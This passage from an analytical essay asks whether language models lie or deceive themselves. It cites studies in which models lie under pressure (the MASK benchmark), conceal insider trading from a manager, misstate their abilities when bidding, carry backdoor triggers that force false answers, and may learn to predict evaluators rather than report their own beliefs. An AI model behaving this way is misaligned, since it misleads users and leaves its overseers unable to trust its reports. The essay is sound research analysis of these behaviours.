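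These results support calling the signal a belief, but they make it harder to see the output side as deceived. If changing the signal changes the output, whatever produces the output already responds to the signal. The speaker in the note-and-report game couldn't see the result of the repair, whereas a network that registers a claim as false, uses that information, and asserts the claim anyway seems to be lying.

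The signal might still reach the output only in some situations. Researchers could check by changing the signal while the model is making the false statement. If the statement stays the same, the output side may be cut off from the signal. But neither side has an obvious aim of its own, so there would be no motive for keeping the signal from the output.

Some mismatches come from the sampling rule. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) measured how two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, scored the possible answers before one was sampled. In one test, the models read a log with seven warnings and were asked whether it contained more than five. They sometimes answered falsely even when they had given the true answer a higher score. The sampling rule excluded very unlikely answers, so a false answer was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of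 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false. If the forty-test system reports success only once, its researchers should check the scores or generate the report many times before they look for a motive.

### The same question with and without pressure

Another approach is to treat a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, and its answer under pressure as its statement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt describes a situation that gives the model a reason to say something false. The researchers also ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer.

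If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief. Another language model identifies the answer each response gives, and a program compares these answers. A response that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but an evasive response doesn't, and neither does a response from a model whose neutral answers were inconsistent. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

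They tested 30 models and listed lying rates for ten, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 334 of the MASK examples. Without any instruction to give a false answer, Qwen3-32B responded deceptively 27% of the time, GLM-4.7-Flash 22% and GPT-OSS-20B 8%. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because a different judge classified the responses and also read the models' reasoning.

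Like the backup in the forty-test case, the neutral question shows what the system treats as true when it has little reason to misreport it. But the neutral and pressured answers come from separate conversations, so neither can influence the other. What the model learned in training is the same in both.

Lying under pressure doesn't require separate aims either. Suppose a single agent gets 1 point for a true answer and 2 points for giving the people in the prompt what they want. It answers a neutral question truthfully. Under pressure, a false answer is worth 2 points and a true one is worth 1, so it lies. Ren and colleagues found something similar when they measured the models' preferences between outcomes. Models that placed a higher value on honest actions lied less.

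MASK's results therefore fit an ordinary lie to someone outside the system. Even this reading assumes an intent to mislead, which the researchers built into the scenarios and didn't test for.

A model's belief might also change under pressure. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context to a statement usually increases the separation between true and false statements in a model's activations. It also reports that context changes the geometry of those activations more when it conflicts with what the model learned in training than when it agrees. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claim to offer new evidence, but applying pressure through a story about a demanding employer still adds context.

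If the pressure changed the model's internal estimate of the poverty rate, the false answer wouldn't be a lie. It would look more like motivated bias in Mele's sense. Researchers could look for such a change by running a well-tested probe under both prompts.

### What feedback can't guarantee

A neutral answer might not express a belief. A model that had learned to give whatever answer its trainers would mark as correct would also answer neutral questions consistently, even when it knew the trainers were wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on a model's answers can't rule out that the model has learned to do this.

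Their example is an agent that labels computer programs as correct or faulty and gets a reward when an engineer agrees. Suppose the engineer checks 1,000 programs during training and never makes a mistake. An honest agent, which reports its own best guess, can earn the reward all 1,000 times. So can an *evaluation simulator*, which works out what the engineer will think and reports that. Their reports differ only later, when a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. If both agents detect the fault, only the honest one reports it.

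The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The evaluator rewards the answer it considers most likely to be true.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions, but would make some under other conditions.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally under the training conditions.

Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. During training the evaluator's best guess is always true, so both agents perform optimally and training can't favor the honest one. More training examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two agents would agree on those too.

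This limits what anyone can learn about a believer from its behaviour. When people can check a model's answers, they still can't tell from those answers whether it is reporting its own beliefs or predicting theirs. The difference hardly matters for the poverty rate, where the two should match. It matters more when the model knows something its evaluators don't, which is also when access to its beliefs would be most useful.

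The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a simulator, or that testers can never detect one from its behaviour. A tester could plant a fault that the engineer would miss and see how the agent labels the program, although this would test only the kinds of fault the tester thought of. Real training methods may favour some optimal agents over others, though not necessarily the honest ones. The theorem doesn't cover feedback based on a model's activations, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work.

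The theorem also gives no reason to divide the model into a believer and a speaker, since an evaluation simulator that misreports its beliefs is simply lying to the user.

### Reasoning and the answer that follows

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model takes it as input when producing the answer. In some of his experiments, Shkolnikov let the models reason before answering a question about insider trading. The eventual answer had already appeared in about 87% of the reasoning texts before he measured the model's preference.

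But the answer stage usually has access to everything the reasoning stage saw. In the forty-test case, that includes the log, so reasoning that left out the failures would hide them only if the model relied on the reasoning and ignored the log, or if the system had deleted the log to save space.

An experimenter could insert reasoning that omits the failures and compare the final reports with and without the log. If the model reports success only when the log is missing, it depends on the reasoning for its information. That would establish a path and a difference in information, but not a motive.

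A contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer doesn't alone prove deception. The monitor that Asad and colleagues used to classify responses also required evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. The reasoning may also poorly describe how the model reached its answer.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options described by graded attributes, to compare the attribute a model named as most important with the one that structured its choices. A mismatch could be an innocent failure of self-knowledge, in which the speaker has no access to the believer.

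### A later report and an earlier choice

Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* that asking a model whether it knew its answer was false isn't enough to establish whether it did, because models make things up and may lie. Shkolnikov adds the problem of *deferred commitment*, his term for the mistake of treating a model's later report of a choice or a reason as evidence that the model had already settled on it.

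He demonstrates it with a guessing game. He gave the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. But every run had the same text up to "DONE", and the text so far determines the model's state, so the runs couldn't have contained different secret choices at that point. The differences appeared only when the models answered the question.

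In another version, he told the models which option was their secret choice. They then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability when he asked. Both models also recovered the option's value in all 160 cases when he asked for that instead of its number. They can therefore keep a secret choice when the text contains one. When he let a model state a choice and then asked for its reasons, the explanation fitted the choice, but this didn't show that those reasons had produced the choice.

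The argument rules out an earlier choice only when the answer differs between runs. If a model answered "7" every time, its state after "DONE" might already have favoured 7. Nor does the argument rule out general knowledge, since whatever a model has learned about the poverty rate is present in every run. Deferred commitment is therefore a stronger objection to claims that a model decided to lie on a particular occasion than to claims about what it knows.

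It also weakens one of the checks on MASK. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had lied, using a question designed to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o can usually recognise a false answer on rereading it, but not that it detected the falsehood while writing.

A control would be to give the model a false answer written by another model and ask whether the answer was a lie. If it did equally well, rereading alone might explain its success with its own answers. Gibbins and Douglas used a similar control when they replaced the listener's own voice with someone else's.

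### Bidders that stop admitting their deceptions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) apply the term "self-deception" directly to language models. In their experiments, models bid for contracts. Each bidder has a private profile of its real abilities and costs, and the client chooses between the bids without seeing the profiles. In one scenario, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000, and one bidder is a junior developer who needs 21 days. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor that checks the bidders' statements against their profiles.

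After a session of five rounds, the bidder reflects on how it did and rewrites its instructions once. The model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training, don't change. Some bidders get no advice on the rewrite, some are told to be honest, and others get advice that encourages deception and puts winning above ethics.

The researchers used ten scenarios to compare the bidders' assessments of their own statements with the auditor's. *Recall*, the share of the deceptions found by the auditor that the bidders also acknowledged, was 1.00 without advice or with advice to be honest. With the deceptive advice, it fell to 0.67 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.70 for Qwen3-Max-Preview. *Precision* was still 1.00, so whenever a bidder called a statement deceptive, the auditor agreed. Ying and colleagues suggest that the conflict between safety training and the goal of winning makes the models overlook their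 own deceptions.

The falling recall has other explanations. With the same weights, the network acknowledged every deception under one set of instructions but failed to acknowledge about three in ten under another. It might have failed to recognise them, or it might have recognised and denied them, in keeping with advice to win at all costs. It might also have started using the word "deception" more narrowly because its instructions had presented such tactics as acceptable. The deceptions may also have been subtler.

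Showing the same model the missed statements without the deceptive advice would help explain why it missed them. If it then recognised them, they weren't too subtle for it, and the advice must have affected how it judged them or what it reported.

The paper's examples of rationalisation also look unlike self-deception, because all three models accurately describe what they did and make excuses for it. Gemini admits that it understated its budget but calls this a necessary strategic move. Qwen acknowledges that it withheld information but blames its instructions. Kimi-K2 calls its misleading claims "bluffing".

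Even a sincere denial wouldn't show that the bidder was unaware of the falsehood when it made the bid, because the assessment comes afterwards. The bidders' reflections suggest they planned many of the deceptions. Without advice, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%.

The bid may influence the later assessment, as it would if a speaker misled a believer, but nothing the bidder does depends on that assessment. A tester could give the junior developer the contract and ask for a work schedule. If the developer plans 21 days of work while denying that it lied about the deadline, it is still lying. If it plans to finish in 14 days, it may have come to believe its own bid.

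### Predicting one's own deception

Asad and colleagues changed a model's weights and found that it could still recognise its own deceptions. They trained Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 ethical dilemmas in which the target answer was the unethical option. They then gave the model a definition of deception and asked whether each of several responses it had written was deceptive. The retrained model recognised between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses, compared with between 88% and 95% for the original model.

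In a self-prediction test, the model saw two of its responses to the same question, one deceptive and one not, in random order. It had to say which it would be more likely to give, regardless of which was more ethical. The researchers used two sets of scenarios:

| Share of pairs in which it predicted the deceptive response | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| ThoughtCrime (ethical dilemmas) | 8.8% | 48.2% |
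| DeceptionBench (conflicting motives and outside pressure) | 31.0% | 73.5% |

This looks like the reverse of self-deception. Training pushed the model towards unethical answers, and its predictions about its own answers shifted the same way. Someone with a flattering false belief about herself would have kept predicting honest answers.

The result doesn't establish self-knowledge, because the retrained model may have picked the response it now favoured without representing anything about its own behaviour. A stricter test would compare the predicted share of deceptive responses with the actual share on the same questions. The model's ability to recognise deception is also evidence only of what it can do when rereading a response. Probes on its activations could identify deceptive responses, but the researchers found no evidence that this signal was active while the model was writing them.

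They also asked three models to rate each answer twice, once for how likely it was to be true (*belief*) and once for how firmly the model could defend it (*commitment*). When they told Qwen3-32B to give a believable falsehood, its deceptive answers on ThoughtCrime averaged 0.07 for belief and 0.44 for commitment. When they also asked for the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85 and belief fell to 0.05. When Qwen and GLM deceived without being told to, commitment exceeded belief by less, between 0.03 and 0.31 on average.

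A model's commitment to a claim that it doesn't seem to believe may resemble Audi's avowal, but it doesn't qualify as one. An avowal has to be sincere, and a model that rates its own claim as 5% likely to be true isn't sincere in making it. The commitment and likelihood ratings also come from the same model in the same response, so they don't separate a believer from a speaker.

Some models did rate their false answers as true. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of them, versions of Gemma and Qwen, gave these false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. Without the trigger, both answered at least 90% of the questions correctly.

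This is a little like Davidson's divided mind, because the same network gives contradictory answers and rates both as probably true. But the answers come from different prompts, and no part of the network benefits from keeping them separate. The model may also rate an answer as probably true just because it gave that answer. If the model also acted on the false answer, that would be better evidence of a false belief, but training would have caused the error without one part of the model misleading another.

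### Looking for a deceiver between two stages

None of these findings meets the conditions for internal deception. A better place to look would be a system that runs a language model in stages and discards information between them, because one stage could then lack information that another had.

One of Shkolnikov's experiments could be adapted for this purpose. He had the models play Alpha, an automated trader that has acted on an insider tip, and asked whether Alpha had received non-public information. In some runs, the prompt stated that Alpha's manager, Amy, already knew about the tip. In others, she knew only what Alpha told her. The models' preference for concealing the tip was stronger when Amy didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen.

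The effect was 59 and 25 points when he framed the question positively, but only 8 and 1 when he framed it negatively. This is still better evidence of deception than a false answer alone, because the preference depended on whether there was anyone to fool.

A later stage of the same system could take Amy's place. In the forty-test case, the first stage would read the log and write a summary, and the second would decide whether to delete the backup. The experimenter would tell the first stage whether the second would also see the log. If the first stage left out the failures through simple error, it would do so about equally often either way. If it left them out mainly when the second stage couldn't see the log, it would be adjusting the summary to what the second stage could check, which a fixed filter wouldn't do. If the second stage then deleted the backup when it had only the summary,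 but kept it when it could also see the log, the summary would have misled the part that decides for the whole system.

The experimenter would still have to find out what the first stage had to gain, perhaps by changing the system's rewards and retraining it. Giving the two stages conflicting instructions would be easier, but the motive would then come from the prompt.

Shkolnikov found that models preferred concealment much more when he gave them a deceptive tactic than when he gave them only an objective and a situation in which concealment would be useful. The difference was about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. If one stage misled the other only when the instructions supplied a deceptive tactic, the experiment would show that designers can build internal deception, but not whether training ever produces it.
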